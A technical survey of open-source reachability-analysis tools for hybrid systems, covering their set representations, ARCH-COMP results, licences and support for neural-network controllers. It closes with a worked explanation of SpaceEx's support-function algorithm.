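# Open-source reachability libraries for hybrid systems and what they need to handle neural-network controllers

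## Background: hybrid systems, reachable sets and a neural network in the loop

Reachability analysis computes every state that a dynamical system can reach from a given set of starting states, under any disturbance within given limits. Engineers use it to prove that a system is safe, for example that a car under cruise control never hits the one ahead or that a tank never overflows. The idea comes from model checking, which was developed in the early 1980s to prove that digital systems meet their requirements. Researchers extended it to continuous and hybrid systems in the 1990s, and the first tools that could handle nontrivial differential equations followed in the early 2000s, as Althoff, Frehse and Girard recount in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (2021).

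Much reachability software is open source. SpaceEx, which Goran Frehse and colleagues in Grenoble presented in 2011, specialises in large systems with linear dynamics. JuliaReach is a suite of packages in the programming language Julia. Both were designed for hybrid systems whose controllers are short formulas rather than neural networks.

### A bouncing ball as a hybrid automaton

A hybrid system mixes smooth motion with sudden changes. The usual small example is a ball that falls, hits the floor and bounces. Frehse (2015), in *Verification of Hybrid Systems and Validation of Controllers*, writes it as a hybrid automaton with two variables, the height x and the velocity v:

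- The **mode** is free fall. This automaton has only one; others have many.
- The **differential equation** of the mode is x′ = v, v′ = −g, with g = 9.81 m/s².
- The **invariant**, the condition for staying in the mode, is x ≥ 0.
- The **guard**, the condition that permits a jump, is x = 0 and v < 0: the ball is on the floor and moving down.
- The **reset**, the change of state that the jump makes, is v := −cv, where c lies between 0 and 1 and is the fraction of its speed that the ball keeps after the impact.

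A ball dropped from 1 m with c = 0.8 reaches the floor after 0.45 s at 4.43 m/s. The reset changes its velocity to 3.54 m/s upwards, and the ball climbs to 0.64 m before it falls again. A thermostat would need two modes, heater on and heater off, each with its own equation for the temperature, and a jump from each mode to the other. In general, a state of the automaton consists of the current mode and the values of the continuous variables, and a run alternates between smooth motion and jumps.

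A guard permits a jump but does not force it. Most reachability tools follow this rule, while most simulators take a jump as soon as its guard allows it, so a model moved from a simulator to a reachability tool can gain behaviours that never appeared in simulation. Both interpretations give the same result for the ball, because once it touches the floor on the way down, falling further would break the invariant and the jump is the only way to continue.

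### The reachable set and the safety question

Write ξ(t, x₀, w) for the state at time t of a system that starts at x₀ and meets the disturbance w along the way. If X₀ is the set of allowed starting states and W the set of allowed disturbance values, the reachable set at time t is

Reach_t(X₀) = { ξ(t, x₀, w) : x₀ ∈ X₀ and w(s) ∈ W for all s between 0 and t }.

The reachable set over a span of time is the union of these sets for all t in the span. For a hybrid automaton, it consists of every pair of mode and continuous state that lies on some run. The safety question is whether the reachable set contains any dangerous state.

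Simulation cannot settle this, because it follows one starting state and one disturbance at a time, and there are infinitely many of each. Maler (2014), in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, describes reachability computation as exhaustive breadth-first simulation, which takes all states the system can be in now, finds all states it can be in one step later, and repeats. For a helicopter model with 28 state variables, Frehse equates one reachability computation with more than 2²⁸ (about 268 million) simulations of corner cases.

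Sets behave less simply than points, though, because part of a set can bounce before the rest. Suppose the ball starts anywhere between 0.9 m and 1.1 m. It hits the floor after 0.43 s from the lowest height and after 0.47 s from the highest, so at 0.45 s the reachable set is in two pieces, one still falling at 4.4 m/s and the other rising at more than 3 m/s.

### Why tools settle for an over-approximation

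No algorithm can compute the exact reachable set of every hybrid system. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke et al., 1998) proves that reachability is undecidable even for timed automata with a single stopwatch. A timed automaton has only clocks, which all run at rate 1, and a stopwatch is a clock that can also be stopped. The proof encodes a two-counter machine, a simple computer, in such an automaton, so an algorithm for reachability would also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible. The paper also gives an algorithm for a narrower class, the initialized rectangular automata. In each mode of these automata, every variable's rate of change lies in a fixed interval. No guard compares two variables, and a variable is reset whenever its interval changes. The bouncing ball is outside this class because the rate of change of x depends on v.

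Reachability remains undecidable in general even with a time limit. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues, 2011) showed that the time-bounded problem is decidable for rectangular automata whose rates are all non-negative and undecidable once rates of both signs occur. Tools work over bounded time for a practical reason, since a finite horizon can be divided into a finite number of steps. Without a horizon, the loop ends only when a newly computed set lies inside the sets already found, which may never happen. A finite horizon does not limit the number of jumps, however. The ball dropped from 1 m with c = 0.8 bounces infinitely often within the first 4.1 s, because each bounce takes 0.8 times as long as the one before.

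Reachability tools compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and is usually somewhat larger. If the larger set contains no dangerous state, neither does the true one. A method that guarantees this containment is called sound. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives the short induction behind the guarantee. The computed set contains the true set at the start. Suppose it still does after k steps. The next step moves the computed set forward and adds a bound on the error of every approximation made in doing so, so the result contains every state reachable from the computed set in one step. These include every state reachable from the true set, so the containment also holds after k + 1 steps.

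That argument applies only to the model. If the real machine can do something that the equations leave out, the proof does not cover it.

### Verified, falsified, unknown

Of the three results a tool can return, "verified" means that the over-approximation satisfies the requirement, so by soundness the system does too, and "falsified" means that the tool has found a concrete run that breaks the requirement. CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, looks for such a run by random simulation. It then repeats the run with reachability analysis, because a simulation has numerical errors and does not prove the violation by itself.

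"Unknown" means that the tool has neither proved the system safe nor found a run that violates the safety requirement. The computed set overlaps the dangerous states, but the system may never be able to reach any state in the overlap. Xie and Alanwar write that this answer carries no information, since it occurs both for unsafe systems and for safe ones whose enclosures are too loose.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), from the annual friendly competition ARCH-COMP, compares four tools on systems with neural-network controllers. On one double pendulum, CORA returns "unknown" after 6 seconds. CROWN-Reach, a tool from the University of Illinois, verifies the same pendulum by dividing the starting set into 225 parts, and JuliaReach does so with 72 parts in 14 minutes. On a quadrotor, CORA verifies the system in 33 seconds, while JuliaReach returns "unknown"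 and can verify it only from a starting set a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions. Both systems are safe, and the tools returned "unknown" because the sets they computed were too wide to prove it.

### The five operations on sets

Whatever shape a library uses to store its sets, its algorithms keep calling for the same few operations.

| Operation | Definition | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
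| Linear map | MP = { Mx : x ∈ P } | Advance a set by one time step of a linear system; apply a reset |
| Minkowski sum | P ⊕ Q = { p + q : p ∈ P, q ∈ Q } | Add the effect of a disturbance, or an error bound |
| Convex hull | The smallest convex set that contains both P and Q | Cover the motion between two points in time; merge sets |
| Intersection | P ∩ Q | Find the states that satisfy a guard, an invariant or the definition of "dangerous" |
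| Inclusion test | Is P ⊆ Q? | Check that a goal is certainly reached; recognise states already explored |

Sets computed only at the ends of the time steps can miss a guard that the system crosses between them. Frehse shows this happening to the bouncing ball in exact arithmetic, where a later set in the sequence comes out empty. A tool therefore needs a flowpipe, a sequence of sets that also covers the times in between. The usual method is to take the convex hull of two successive sets and enlarge it by an error bound.

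No way of storing sets makes all five operations fast. Polytopes stored as lists of inequalities, for example, are easy to intersect but take a lot of computation to add. Keeping the sets exact also takes more computation with each step. Maler points out that if a tool stores both the current set and the disturbance by their corners, each step multiplies the number of candidate corners by the number of corners of the disturbance. With four corners each, ten steps give over four million candidates, and in high dimensions nobody knows an efficient way to remove the false ones. Tools therefore repeatedly replace a complicated set with a simpler one that encloses it, which can add states the system cannot reach.

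### The wrapping effect

The solutions of the system x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ circle the origin. If the initial set is a square box of half-width 0.1, each time step of 0.1 rotates the box by 0.1 radian. The rotated square no longer lines up with the axes, so a tool that stores only axis-parallel boxes must draw a new box around it. The new half-width is the old one multiplied by cos 0.1 + sin 0.1, a factor of about 1.095.

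| Time | Exact half-width along x₁ | Half-width with a new box at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.2 | 0.118 | 0.120 |
| 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.131 |
| 0.4 | 0.131 | 0.144 |
| 0.5 | 0.136 | 0.157 |

Each box is the tightest one around the set it encloses, but it includes corners that the system cannot reach, and the next step propagates those corners as if they were reachable. The resulting growth of the boxes is called the wrapping effect. After 63 steps, about one full turn, the true set is back almost exactly where it began, while the boxes have reached a half-width of about 30.

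Shorter steps do not help here. With steps of 0.05, the half-width at time 0.5 is 0.161, and it approaches 0.165 as the steps shrink. Althoff and colleagues note that for linear systems in general, more steps no longer guarantee a smaller error once a method simplifies its sets at every step. Rotating the original box by the full 0.5 radian and only then drawing a box around it reduces the half-width to 0.136. For linear systems, there are efficient ways to organise the whole computation like this. A network in the loop makes it much harder, because the set that goes into the network depends on everything that happened before.

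### The network as a controller

A feedforward network computes its output in layers. Layer i takes the vector z from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies a fixed function σ to each entry:

zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

Training sets the weights and biases. The activation function σ is usually ReLU, tanh or the sigmoid. ReLU, max(0, s), returns 0 for negative s and s for positive s. Tanh and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), are smooth S-shaped curves; tanh runs from −1 to 1 and the sigmoid from 0 to 1. Without σ, the layers would combine into a single linear map, which reachability tools can already handle.

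A motor controller that applies u = −kx, limited to ±1, can be written as a network with two ReLU neurons. If s = −kx, the output is ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s − 1) − 1. Its graph has three straight pieces, so a hybrid automaton could handle it with three modes. But n ReLU neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of "on" and "off", each with its own linear formula, so using one mode per combination soon becomes impractical. The networks in Sasaki and colleagues' benchmarks are small by machine-learning standards, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons, but one robot controller there has 128 ReLU neurons and a car controller has 500 neurons in a single layer.

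### The sample-and-hold loop

At each time kδ, where δ is the control period and k = 0, 1, 2, …, the controller reads the state x(kδ), computes u = N(x(kδ)) using the network N, and holds u constant until the next reading. Between readings, the plant (the physical system under control) follows x′ = f(x, u).

This loop is itself a hybrid automaton. *Model Predictive Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2026) makes the held input part of the state and adds a clock. While the plant moves, the input has derivative zero and the clock runs at rate 1. When the clock reaches δ, a jump resets it to zero and gives the input a new value. In principle, a library for hybrid systems already covers this case, except that one of the resets is now a neural network.

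Holding the control input constant between updates can change whether a system meets its requirement. Three of the tools in the 2026 competition verify a single pendulum whose controller updates every 0.05 s. The fourth, immrax, supports only continuous feedback. With continuous feedback, the same network and pendulum violate the requirement, because from one corner of the starting set the angle does not enter the allowed range in time.

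Most tools follow a simple scheme, which *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes as a loop over control periods. In each period, the tool first encloses all outputs that the network can produce for the current set of states. It then computes a flowpipe for the plant over that period, assuming that the input is constant but could be any value in the enclosure. The set at the end of the period becomes the current set for the next one.

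A neural-network controller gives the library a different problem from the one it was designed to solve. With a linear control law u = Kx in continuous feedback, the plant x′ = Ax + Bu becomes x′ = (A + BK)x, which is again linear, so the tool doesn't have to handle the controller separately. A network can't be absorbed this way. It is a function with hundreds of nonlinear pieces, and the tool must enclose its output afresh in every control period. The quadrotor's controller has 192 sigmoid neurons and acts 50 times in 5 seconds, so the tool must compute 9,600 sigmoid bounds in one pass over the horizon. Each bound adds a little width to the set of inputs and, through the plant, to the next set of states that the network receives. If the tool also doesn't track which input belongs to which state, it has to allow for every pairing of the two, including a hard push to the left when the system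 is already far to the left.

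## Choosing a tool: what is available and what each one accepts

The plant's equations determine which tools can analyse it. Tool developers sort these equations into three classes. With piecewise constant dynamics, every variable changes at a fixed rate within a mode, or at a rate between fixed limits, like a clock that may run up to 10% fast or slow. Linear dynamics have the form x′ = Ax + Bu, where A and B are constant matrices and u is an input or disturbance. All other equations are nonlinear, such as those with the sine of a variable or a product of two variables. Piecewise constant dynamics are linear dynamics with A = 0 and the rate as the input, so a tool for linear plants can analyse them, though it usually needs more time than a specialised one.

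### General-purpose tools

In the table, "guards" means the user can write jump conditions into the model and the tool finds the jumps itself. "Networks" means the tool can enclose a network's output without other software. A dash means the developers don't mention the feature in their description of the tool.

| Tool | Language | Terms | Dynamics | Guards | Networks | Latest dated sign of activity |
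|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceEx | C++ | Open source | Piecewise constant, linear | Yes | — | ARCH-COMP 2021, linear |
| JuliaReach | Julia | Open source | Linear, nonlinear | Yes | Yes | ARCH-COMP 2026, three categories |
| CORA | MATLAB | Public code, needs a MATLAB licence | Linear, nonlinear | Yes | Yes | ARCH-COMP 2026, three categories |
| Flow* | C++ | Open source | Nonlinear | Yes | — | Part of CROWN-Reach, 2026 |
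| HyPro / HyDRA | C++ | Public code | Linear | Yes | — | ARCH-COMP 2021, linear |
| XSpeed | C++ | Public code | Linear | Yes | — | ARCH-COMP 2026, piecewise constant |
| Ariadne | C++, optional Python interface | Open source | Nonlinear | Yes | — | ARCH-COMP 2026, nonlinear |
| DynIbex | C++ | Free download | Nonlinear | — | — | ARCH-COMP 2026, nonlinear |
| Verse | Python | Open source | Linear, nonlinear | Yes | — | ARCH-COMP 2023, linear |
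| TERA | Python | GPLv2 | Nonlinear | Yes | Planned | Conference paper, June 2026 |

HyPro is a library of set representations, and HyDRA is the analysis tool on top of it.

A tool that accepts a class of dynamics may not accept every plant in that class. For hybrid systems, Flow* requires the differential equations, guards and resets to be polynomial, according to RWTH Aachen University's page on the tool. SpaceEx can handle a nonlinear plant only indirectly. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Althoff, Bak and colleagues, 2019) recommends replacing the plant with a piecewise linear approximation and adding the approximation error as a disturbance. SpaceEx also does not scale well beyond about 500 variables, according to *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (Althoff, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2021).

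JuliaReach's nonlinear solver does not support disturbances that change over time. In one 2026 benchmark, a tool must verify that a car avoids collisions while errors in its steering and acceleration vary freely. JuliaReach's developers instead treated each error as an unknown constant. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) report in the competition's nonlinear category that JuliaReach then verified the car in 32 seconds, while CORA took 152. The two times are not comparable, because JuliaReach's proof does not cover runs in which an error changes. Ariadne did not attempt this benchmark because it can currently express disturbances only in purely continuous systems.

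XSpeed's developers make a similar change to piecewise constant models. The original models allow a rate to vary between two limits, but the developers add a variable that fixes the rate at one value between them. This excludes runs in which the rate changes within a mode.

Verse offers a weaker guarantee than the other tools. It simulates a finite number of trajectories and learns from them a bound on how fast neighbouring trajectories can move apart. *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Althoff, Forets et al., 2023) describes the learning algorithm as probabilistic, so Verse's sets are guaranteed to contain the true ones only if the learned bound is right. But Verse is convenient for scenarios with several vehicles, because users write the jumps as ordinary Python code and the library extracts the guards and resets from it.

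TERA is the newest tool in the table. In *TERA*, Iraky and Sogokon (2026) present it as the first free, Python-native framework that uses Taylor models for continuous, hybrid and stochastic systems. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the initial state and time, plus an interval that bounds its error. TERA does its algebra in the open-source mathematics system SageMath and controls rounding so that the enclosure stays rigorous. It computed the reachable set of a seven-variable biochemical model up to time 20 in 13 seconds, and it also handles a bouncing ball and a 12-variable quadrotor. For plants with random noise, it computes sets that contain the trajectory with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. Iraky and Sogokon mention neural-network control only as a long-term goal. They don't compare running times with other tools, and TERA did not enter the 2026 competition, so its performance against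 CORA or JuliaReach on the same machine is not yet known.

### Licences

The code of these tools is free to download, but running CORA requires MATLAB, which is commercial software. That can rule CORA out for automated tests on many machines or for projects meant to ship as a self-contained program.

The licence matters most to someone who wants to combine code from several tools. TERA uses version 2 of the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to provide the source code under the same terms. RWTH Aachen University's *SpaceEx with CEGAR*, an extension that refines SpaceEx's analysis step by step, uses version 3. A developer may not distribute a program that combines version-3 code with code licensed under version 2 alone, so combining these two tools would depend on whether TERA's licence terms also permit later versions. For the tools that the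 table lists as open source or public code, the licence file in the repository sets the terms, and if there is no licence, publication alone does not give permission to reuse the code.

### Tools built for neural loops

CORA and JuliaReach began as general reachability software and later added neural-network analysis. Other groups built tools for the closed loop from the start, often using an existing library for the plant.

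| Tool | Built on | When the controller acts | Latest dated sign of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-Reach | auto_LiRPA for the network, Flow* for the plant | Once per control period | ARCH-COMP 2026 |
| immrax | JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing | Continuously | ARCH-COMP 2026 |
| POLAR | Flow* | Once per control period | POLAR-Express paper, 2023 |
| NNV | MATLAB | Once per control period | Before ARCH-COMP 2026 |
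| Verisig | Flow* | Once per control period | Before ARCH-COMP 2026 |

Sasaki and colleagues list NNV and Verisig among the past entrants in the neural category. CROWN-Reach and immrax both have public code and can use graphics processors. CROWN-Reach's developers were still preparing a paper on its algorithm in 2026, so anyone who wants the details has to read the code. Users can also differentiate through immrax's whole reachability computation to train a network that is easier to verify. However, immrax only accepts continuous feedback, which is a serious restriction because most real controllers sample the state.

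### Who still competes

Fewer tools enter the linear category of ARCH-COMP than in its early years.

| Year | Entrants | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9 | Flow*, C2E2, HyDRA and others |
| 2019 | 7 | CORA, CORA/SX, HyDRA, Hylaa, JuliaReach, SpaceEx, XSpeed |
| 2020 | 8 | CORA, C2E2, HyDRA, Hylaa, Hylaa-Continuous, JuliaReach, SpaceEx, XSpeed |
| 2021 | 4 | CORA, HyDRA, JuliaReach, SpaceEx |
| 2022 | 2 | CORA, JuliaReach |
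| 2023 | 3 | CORA, JuliaReach, Verse |
| 2024–2026 | 2 | CORA, JuliaReach |

The early figures come from *ARCH-COMP18 Category Report* (Althoff, Bak and colleagues, 2018), the 2019 report and *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (2020). They slightly overstate the variety of tools, because CORA/SX was CORA's basic algorithm ported into SpaceEx and Hylaa entered twice in 2020. The number of entrants fell most sharply between 2020 and 2022, when six of the eight left. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (2022), *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) and *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) each list only CORA and JuliaReach, as do Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026) for the latest edition.

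The remaining tools have improved. One benchmark models heat spreading through a block, and its second-largest version has 125,000 variables. No entrant could solve that version in continuous time in 2021, but CORA solved it in about 20 minutes in 2026.

SpaceEx has not been entered in the competition's linear category since 2021, but Verimag's *SpaceEx* page still lists it under "Active maintenance, plans for future evolution". Frehse and colleagues developed the tool at Verimag, a laboratory in Grenoble. The label is undated and is one of the standard ones in Verimag's software list, where a polyhedra library, for example, has only "basic maintenance". Frehse left Grenoble for ENSTA Paris in 2018, and he is the only person listed for SpaceEx in the 2021 competition report. The *SpaceEx* entry in CPS-VO's catalogue of tools for cyber-physical systems also lists the tool as active, again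 without a date. Anyone who wants to build on SpaceEx should therefore first install it and run one of the shared benchmark models.

A tool's absence from a competition category shows only that nobody entered it that year. Entering takes work because each team in 2026 had to supply scripts and a Dockerfile (a recipe for rebuilding the program with everything it depends on), according to EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026). Some absent tools are still in use. XSpeed left the linear category after 2020, but Bu, Kundu and colleagues (2026) list it among the four entrants for piecewise constant dynamics. Flow* computes the plant's motion inside CROWN-Reach. NNV did not compete in 2026, even though it comes from Vanderbilt University, whose researchers lead that year's report on neural control.

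SpaceEx's model format is still in use, although SpaceEx no longer enters the competition. The organisers supplied every linear benchmark in this format in 2021, and CORA, JuliaReach and XSpeed can all read it. One paper at the 2026 workshop extends the format with temporal logic, a language for requirements such as "the car eventually returns to its lane". A model written for SpaceEx therefore remains useful even if the program no longer runs.

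Taking part is better evidence, since it shows that the code runs and that someone maintains it. It is weaker evidence of how the tool will behave for a newcomer, because the developers choose the benchmarks together and often tune their tools to each one by hand. The linear category therefore includes randomly generated systems that no developer sees in advance, to measure what an ordinary user would get. In 2026 CORA solved all six, the largest with 5,000 variables, in under 50 seconds each. JuliaReach, using a simple loop that kept shortening the time step, solved those with 10 and 50 variables, crashed on the one with 100 and had no result for the three larger ones.

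### Which tool to try first

The starting point for choosing a tool is the plant's dynamics, considered without the network. For piecewise constant dynamics, the first tool to try is Nanjing University's BACH, which checks all paths up to a given number of jumps. On a model of five cars keeping their distance, BACH covered 30 jumps in 0.33 seconds, while XSpeed took 276 seconds to cover two.

CORA is the best first choice for a linear plant because it needs the least tuning. JuliaReach is the natural choice for users without MATLAB, and it can be the faster of the two when experts use it. On a vibrating beam with 2,000 variables and a constant load, JuliaReach took 4 seconds and CORA took 37. But when the load could vary over time, JuliaReach took 869 seconds and CORA took 68.

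For a nonlinear plant, JuliaReach is a good first choice if the disturbances are constant or absent, and CORA is if they vary. On a chemical reaction whose rate constants differ by many orders of magnitude, JuliaReach was faster than Ariadne, CORA and DynIbex in all three settings and also produced the narrowest sets. TERA suits someone who wants to prototype a new method in Python. None of these tools is the right start for requirements that must hold for all time rather than up to a horizon, but KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, can handle them.

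The next step is to add the jumps. For linear plants with guards, CORA remains a suitable choice, and SpaceEx can serve as an independent check if it still installs. If the jumps happen at fixed times, JuliaReach has a dedicated algorithm. JuliaReach is also a good first try for nonlinear plants with guards, because its documentation includes worked examples such as a spacecraft rendezvous and a predator-prey model whose trajectories only graze the guard. Ariadne is an alternative if the model has no disturbances.

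The network is the last factor to consider when choosing a tool. If the plant has no jumps of its own and the controller samples the state, CORA is a good first choice. It runs without manual steps on most benchmarks and imports networks in ONNX, a common exchange format. If CORA returns "unknown" or MATLAB is not available, the next option is CROWN-Reach, which splits the starting set automatically. For a controller that acts continuously, immrax is the recommended tool.

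For a plant with guards and a neural-network controller, the choice narrows to CORA and JuliaReach. They are the only two of the four neural-network entrants in 2026 whose developers also describe support for hybrid plants. CORA analyzes both the plant and the network in one toolbox. In JuliaReach, ClosedLoopReachability.jl calls one package for the plant and another for the network, which makes either one easier to replace.

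## Bounding linear motion with support functions: how SpaceEx works

SpaceEx has no component for a neural network, but its method for bounding linear plants outlasted its participation in the competition. JuliaReach's *Support-function based method (LGG09)* documents the same algorithm for users of the Julia library. The algorithm avoids the wrapping effect entirely while the system stays in one mode, but only because the motion is linear. Adding a neural network to the loop makes the motion nonlinear.

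### One platform, three algorithms

SpaceEx has three parts: a graphical editor where users draw their model, an analysis core that computes the reachable sets, and a web interface that passes the model and settings to the core and plots the result. A CPS-VO tutorial has users run the core on a virtual machine and open the interface from there.

SpaceEx's core can hold several algorithms because, according to Verimag, reachability algorithms differ in how they store sets and which dynamics they accept, but all need to read a model, compute successor sets and display them. The user picks an algorithm by choosing a "scenario". *HyReach* (Ben Makhlouf, Hansen and Kowalewski, 2017) lists three. PHAVer handles piecewise constant dynamics. LGG, named after Colas Le Guernic and Antoine Girard, handles linear dynamics with support functions. STC is a later version of LGG that treats time as an extra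 dimension.

According to Ben Makhlouf and colleagues, the PHAVer and LGG scenarios share only the interface, so a developer can't use a component of one in the other. PHAVer also existed as a separate program, which Verimag's *PHAVer* page lists as no longer maintained.

### Models made of components

A SpaceEx model is a network of components, each of them a hybrid automaton. In *Modular, Hierarchical Models of Control Systems in SpaceEx*, Donzé and Frehse build a control loop from a plant, a sensor, a controller and an observer, which estimates the state from the sensor's readings. The plant and observer have differential equations, while the sensor and controller have only algebraic ones, such as u = −Kz, where z is the estimated state. These algebraic equations go into the components' invariants. The car controller in the CPS-VO tutorial also has no differential equation, only an invariant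 that ties the input u to the state of the car.

Before the analysis, a transformation eliminates the algebraic equations and brings the dynamics of each mode into the form

x′ = Ax + u, with u ∈ U,

where A is a constant matrix and U is a bounded convex set. Developers call such dynamics affine, because U may include a constant term. The input u is nondeterministic, meaning that it can take any value in U at any moment.

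Each component also declares which variables it controls. A controlled variable keeps its value when another component jumps, while an uncontrolled variable may change at any time to any value that the invariant allows. If a modeller forgets the equation for u, SpaceEx therefore leaves u free rather than assuming it is zero, and the analysis needs some other limit on u to give a useful result.

This form can represent real control software if the control law is simple. *Formal Verification with Reachability* (Frehse, Donzé and colleagues, 2020) describes an electromechanical brake model that combines the plant and controller with a separate automaton for the software's scheduler. The analysis proved that the brake caliper reaches its target within 20 ms.

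### Describing a set by how far it extends

The support function of a set X gives the extent of X in each direction ℓ:

ρ_X(ℓ) = max { ℓ·x : x ∈ X }.

Here ℓ is a vector and ℓ·x is the dot product. For ℓ = (1, 0), ρ_X(ℓ) is the largest x₁ in the set, and for ℓ = (−1, 0) it is the smallest x₁ with its sign reversed. The whole set lies on one side of the flat boundary ℓ·x = ρ_X(ℓ) and touches it. For a closed, bounded convex set, the boundaries in all directions determine the set exactly, and any finite selection of them encloses it in a polyhedron.

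For common shapes the function is easy to evaluate. A box with centre c and half-widths h₁, …, hₙ has

ρ(ℓ) = ℓ·c + h₁|ℓ₁| + … + hₙ|ℓₙ|.

Le Guernic and Girard (2010), in *Reachability analysis of linear systems using support functions*, give similar formulas for ellipsoids and zonotopes. For a polytope stored as inequalities, the tool solves a linear program. Three of the five set operations then reduce to arithmetic:

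| Operation | Rule | Work per direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | ρ_MX(ℓ) = ρ_X(Mᵀℓ) | One matrix-vector product |
| Minkowski sum | ρ_P⊕Q(ℓ) = ρ_P(ℓ) + ρ_Q(ℓ) | One addition |
| Convex hull of P and Q | max(ρ_P(ℓ), ρ_Q(ℓ)) | One comparison |

The first rule holds because ℓ·(Mx) equals (Mᵀℓ)·x, so a tool can apply the transposed matrix to the direction without changing the set. The second holds because p and q can be chosen separately, so ℓ·(p + q) is largest when ℓ·p and ℓ·q are each as large as possible.

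Intersections are harder because the smaller of the two support values is only an upper bound on the support of P ∩ Q, as Le Guernic and Girard point out in *Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems Using Support Functions*. SpaceEx therefore switches to polyhedra when a set meets a guard. A single safety limit needs no intersection, though. If the dangerous states are those with a·x ≥ b, X avoids them exactly when ρ_X(a) < b, which takes one evaluation to check.

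### Covering the time between steps

Without inputs, the solution of x′ = Ax is x(t) = e^(At) x(0), where e^(At) is the matrix exponential. In one time step of length τ, the whole set therefore moves by the same matrix, Φ = e^(Aτ). Sets at times 0, τ, 2τ and so on would still leave gaps, so Le Guernic and Girard begin with a set that covers the entire first step:

Ω₀ = convex hull of X₀ and (ΦX₀ ⊕ τU ⊕ αB).

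ΦX₀ is where the initial states are after one step if there is no input. τU is roughly how far the inputs can push them in that time. The convex hull covers the straight lines between the start and the end of the step. Real trajectories curve, and the inputs act on a state that is itself moving, so the formula adds a ball of radius α, where B is the ball of radius 1 and

α = (e^(‖A‖τ) − 1 − ‖A‖τ) · (R_X + R_U/‖A‖).

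‖A‖ is the norm of the matrix, and R_X and R_U are the largest norms of any initial state and any input.

The rotating box from the background section shows how large α is. With the centre at (1, 0), the half-width still 0.1 and τ = 0.1, the largest x₁ in the set is 1.10000 at time 0 and 1.10449 at time 0.1. It peaks in between at 1.10454, so checking only the two end points would miss the maximum. If the norm of a vector is its largest absolute entry, ‖A‖ is 1, R_X is 1.1 and α is 0.0057. Adding α to the larger end-point value gives a bound of 1.110 for the first step, slightly above the true maximum. Halving the time step reduces α to 0.0014, about a quarter of its previous value.

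### Moving the direction instead of the set

Each later set follows from the one before:

Ωᵢ₊₁ = ΦΩᵢ ⊕ V, with V = τU ⊕ βB.

V is the effect of the inputs during one step. The radius β has the same formula as α without the term R_X, because Ω₀ already covers the curvature of the motion. On polyhedra, this recurrence soon gets too expensive. With the rules for linear maps and sums, it becomes

ρ_Ωᵢ₊₁(ℓ) = ρ_Ωᵢ(Φᵀℓ) + ρ_V(ℓ).

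The extent of the new set in direction ℓ is the extent of the old set in direction Φᵀℓ, plus the effect of the inputs. Applying this repeatedly leads all the way back to the first set. The algorithm starts with r₀ = ℓ and s₀ = 0, and in every step it computes

rᵢ₊₁ = Φᵀrᵢ and sᵢ₊₁ = sᵢ + ρ_V(rᵢ).

The bound for step i is then ρ_Ω₀(rᵢ) + sᵢ, so only the vector rᵢ and the number sᵢ change from step to step.

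For the rotating box, Φᵀ turns the direction (1, 0) into (cos 0.1, sin 0.1), and after five steps into (cos 0.5, sin 0.5). The formula for a box gives the largest x₁ at time 0.5 directly:

cos 0.5 + 0.1(cos 0.5 + sin 0.5) = 1.013.

| Time | Direction | Bound on x₁ | Bound with a new box at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.995, 0.100) | 1.104 | 1.104 |
| 0.2 | (0.980, 0.199) | 1.098 | 1.100 |
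| 0.3 | (0.955, 0.296) | 1.080 | 1.087 |
| 0.4 | (0.921, 0.389) | 1.052 | 1.065 |
| 0.5 | (0.878, 0.479) | 1.013 | 1.035 |

The third column is exact at each of these times. The algorithm avoids wrapping because it never encloses an intermediate result in a simpler shape. It may draw a polyhedron around Ωᵢ for the user, but it does not use that polyhedron to compute Ωᵢ₊₁.

Inputs add a small error in each step. If a disturbance of up to 0.01 acts on the rate of change of each variable, s₅ is 0.0061, while the disturbance's true effect on x₁ is 0.0060. Le Guernic and Girard prove that the total error over a fixed time horizon shrinks at least in proportion to τ.

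For a system with n variables, each direction takes about n² multiplications per step, plus the evaluation of the support functions. A box has 2n directions, so it takes about 2n³ multiplications per step, or about 44,000 for the 28-variable helicopter. The directions are independent, so a tool can divide them among processors.

### Which directions to compute

A template is the list of directions in which the tool evaluates the support function, and the resulting polyhedron is a template polyhedron. Box directions bound each variable from above and below. Octagonal directions also bound the sum and difference of every pair of variables, giving 2n² directions for n variables. Users can add their own directions.

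In the rotating example at time 0.5, the true set is a tilted square with an area of 0.040. The template box around it has an area of 0.074, and the octagon has an area of 0.055. Every face of both shapes touches the square, and the excess area is in the corners.

Analysis time rises quickly as directions are added. In *Towards Efficient Set Representations in SpaceEx*, Frehse, Donzé and colleagues (2011) put the time for a complete analysis of a system with n variables on the order of n³ with box directions and n⁵ with octagonal ones. Doubling the number of variables therefore multiplies the time by about 8 with box directions and 32 with octagonal ones. On a switched oscillator with six variables, using the octagon's 72 constraints instead of the box's 12 made only a minor difference to the result.

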